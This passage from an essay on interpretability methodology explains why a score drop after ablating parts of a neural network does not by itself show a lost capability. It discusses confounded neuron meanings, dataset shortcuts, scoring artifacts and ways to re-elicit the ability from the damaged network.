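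They imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor". The choice depends on one neuron. In the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, so the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. Ablating the neuron would reduce masculine translations in both cases, so researchers can't tell from the fall in the score which one it represents. They have to test sentences where they would expect different results under the two interpretations, such as one about a male nurse.

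Shortcuts in real tests raise the same difficulty. In natural language inference, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Lee and colleagues report that models could often answer correctly on popular datasets after seeing only one of the two sentences, which suggests that a high score doesn't require inference. But later work found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use the shortcut. Ablation could help show whether a model relies on it, if researchers can identify the components involved.

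Lee and colleagues admit that none of the four families of current methods they rate meets all three of their criteria. Ablation is not one of the four, but their criticisms of causal interventions also apply to it. The same intervention often affects several behaviours, has different effects on similar inputs, and fits more than one explanation.

### Lost performance and lost capability

A score that stays high after ablation and one that falls sharply do not support equally strong conclusions. If a damaged network still answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly, its remaining parts are sufficient for that result on that test. The network may be compensating for the loss or using a shortcut, so the score doesn't show that the ablated parts did nothing in the intact network, or that the damaged network would do as well on a different test.

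A collapse in the score shows that the network failed with these prompts, this answer format and this scoring rule. To conclude that the ability is gone, one has to show that the network would also fail under other reasonable conditions, which a single benchmark can't do. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing the questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically shifts the scores of intact models. If rewording alone can do this, an ablation may also lower the score by changing how the network handles the original wording, even if the ability remains.

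Suppose an ablated model always chooses option A. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, it scores 25%, which gives an AIS of 1, the value for complete dependence. Yet the same model might answer every question correctly in its own words. Exact-match scoring, which requires identical text, can also mislead. With its token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. This would count as total failure under exact-match scoring, even though the paraphrase preserved the meaning.

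A network that cannot tell the right answer from the wrong one gets about 50% of two-option questions right. If an ablation lowers accuracy from 90% to 5%, the network must still be telling them apart, because it could not otherwise choose the wrong one so consistently. The AIS would be 2.1, which looks like extreme dependence on the ablated ability, even though the network still has the information needed for the right answer.

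Before claiming that an ablation removed an ability, researchers should try to elicit that ability from the damaged network. They can rephrase the questions, put worked examples in the prompt, accept answers in any format, and check whether the network still gives the correct answer a higher probability than plausible alternatives. If all of these attempts fail, the claim is much more credible.

Researchers can also fine-tune the damaged network briefly, but the result is harder to interpret because the network may learn the ability again. They can compare it with a similar network that never had the ability by giving both the same training. If the damaged network needs far fewer examples to regain the ability than the other needs to learn it, much of what the ability requires probably survived the ablation.
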